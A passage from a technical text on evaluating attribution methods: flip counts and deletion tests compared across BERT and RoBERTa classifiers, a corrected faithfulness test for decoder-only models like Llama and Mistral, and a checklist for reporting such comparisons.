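Gevaert and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is always identical and about 0 if it is random. Most measures scored fairly low, so a comparison on a handful of images can easily mislead. In a worked example, they ran all measures on 64 ImageNet images and discarded the measures with an alpha below 0.3. This removes noisy measures, but a consistent measure can still be wrong. For example, one that always favoured smooth attributions would also have a high alpha.

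The flip count was one of the measures kept after this selection. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of these measures, but DeepSHAP clearly won on the flip count and on the test that masks whole superpixels. A tester who had used only flip counts would therefore have chosen DeepSHAP.

### Comparing one model with another

Researchers have also used flip shares to compare models, on the theory that a model is easier to explain if its decisions flip early. Crothers and colleagues argue against this using eight classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa model for each of four datasets. They ranked the tokens with Integrated Gradients, masked them until the class changed, and scored texts that never flipped as 100%. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

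| Dataset | Model | Never flipped | Mean share, all texts | Mean share, flipped texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 35% | 51% | 24% |
| | RoBERTa | 35.5% | 54.5% | 29% |
| Wikipedia comments | BERT | 9% | 70% | 67% |
| | RoBERTa | 86% | 88% | 16% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 88% | 90% | 14% |
| | RoBERTa | 94% | 95% | 17% |
| Climate tweets | BERT | 5.5% | 32% | 28% |
| | RoBERTa | 14% | 28% | 16% |

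The two models for Wikipedia comments detect toxicity about equally well, with macro F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally) of 90.3 and 90.7 out of 100. Over all texts, BERT's predictions flip after less masking than RoBERTa's. But among the texts whose predictions flip, RoBERTa requires masking only 16% of the tokens, compared with 67% for BERT. These comparisons cover different sets of texts, so neither shows which model is easier to explain.

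Crothers and colleagues trace the missing flips to the task. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic. A model that still classifies the comment as harmless is correct but gets a lower flip share. The models also react differently to inputs unlike their training data. RoBERTa's internal representation of the Wikipedia comments changed less than BERT's as tokens were removed, which may explain why RoBERTa's predictions flipped so rarely.

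Masking can also work like an attack on the model. In a news story about a recall vote in Venezuela, masking only the word "vote" changed BERT's label from world news to business news, although the topic was still the same. Such an early flip is a weakness in the model. Training on texts altered to fool the classifier changed the scores unpredictably. For the RoBERTa model on Civil Comments, the mean share fell from 95% to between 13% and 40%, depending on the type of attack used in training. For the film-review models, it stayed between 50% and 58%.

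Crothers and colleagues still consider masking useful for comparing attributions of the same model, but their warning applies to the gap between TOGLL and Doc2OracLL. Hossain and colleagues conclude that TOGLL depends on a few cues, mostly line breaks, while Doc2OracLL relies on many words. But TOGLL may also be more sensitive to placeholders where line breaks would normally appear, and flip counts alone cannot separate these explanations.

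### Attributions for models that generate text

Most of these studies concern classifiers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) evaluates attributions for language models that write text one token at a time, such as Llama and Mistral. It starts from an existing test that blanks tokens at random. With scores $s_i$ scaled between 0 and 1, the sufficiency version keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$, and the comprehensiveness version removes it with that probability. The test then measures how much the model's next-token predictions change.

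The flaw is that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, DeepLIFT kept 20 and a method called Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores consequently beat six of the seven real methods on sufficiency. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all $m$ scores of an attribution to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

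where $\pi$ is the share of tokens that every method should keep on average. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04 keep about one word in four. With $\alpha = 1/2$ they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words on average, and the order is unchanged. The final score averages the results over values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. Deletion counts need no such correction, because they use only the order of the features and every method masks the same number at each step.

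After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models, averaged over five datasets. On comprehensiveness they still did surprisingly well, averaging 0.78 with Llama, ahead of attention and Value Zeroing at 0.77. Grad-ELLM, the method that Huang and Chan propose, had the best average, 0.92, but its lead comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Over the other four datasets, attention and Value Zeroing average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage because its designers used the same scores to choose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model.

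In a separate test on three classification tasks, Huang and Chan delete tokens in rank order, 5% at a time, and record how often the answer flips. They measure flips instead of probabilities to make the evaluation more robust. They also note that a test based on probabilities should favour Value Zeroing, because the method blanks each token in turn and measures the effect, and they call the method the theoretical upper bound for such a test. That would hold if the effects of tokens added up, but scoring tokens one at a time can rank them poorly when they are redundant, as A and B are in the four-feature model.

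With Llama, Value Zeroing had the highest average flip rate over the 20 steps, at 0.286, compared with 0.284 for the better of two versions of Grad-ELLM and 0.231 for random rankings. If answers stay flipped once they flip, Value Zeroing flipped them only about 5% of the text sooner than a random ranking did. With Mistral, plain attention came first at 0.302. On Llama, Value Zeroing took 45 seconds per film review and attention took 0.3 seconds, so Value Zeroing is hard to justify on this evidence.

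A model that generates its answer may respond to a masked prompt with something other than an allowed label. Without a rule for counting such answers, two testers could get different flip counts from the same outputs. Huang and Chan end the Llama prompts with the markers that open the model's reply, to keep the reply in the expected format.

### What a report of counts must state

Sarpong and Commey ask anyone who publishes attributions to include a check with randomised weights or labels, a measure of faithfulness, a measure of stability under small changes to the input, and the known weaknesses of the method. For others to reproduce a comparison of counts, the report also needs:

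- the exact model, the inputs and how the tester selected them, and what one feature is;
- the settings of each attribution method, its reference input, whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores, and how it breaks ties;
- the output measured, any rescaling, and the threshold fraction or the rule for a flip;
- the replacement value, with the random seed if there is one;
- the search procedure, step size and budget, and whether the count is the first or the lasting crossing;
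- the counts for random and reversed rankings of the same inputs;
- the number of inputs without a count for each method, and how the summaries treat them;
- medians and quartiles, both as counts and as shares of the input, with the wins, losses and ties for each pair of methods;
- a file with every count for every input, so that readers can apply a different summary.
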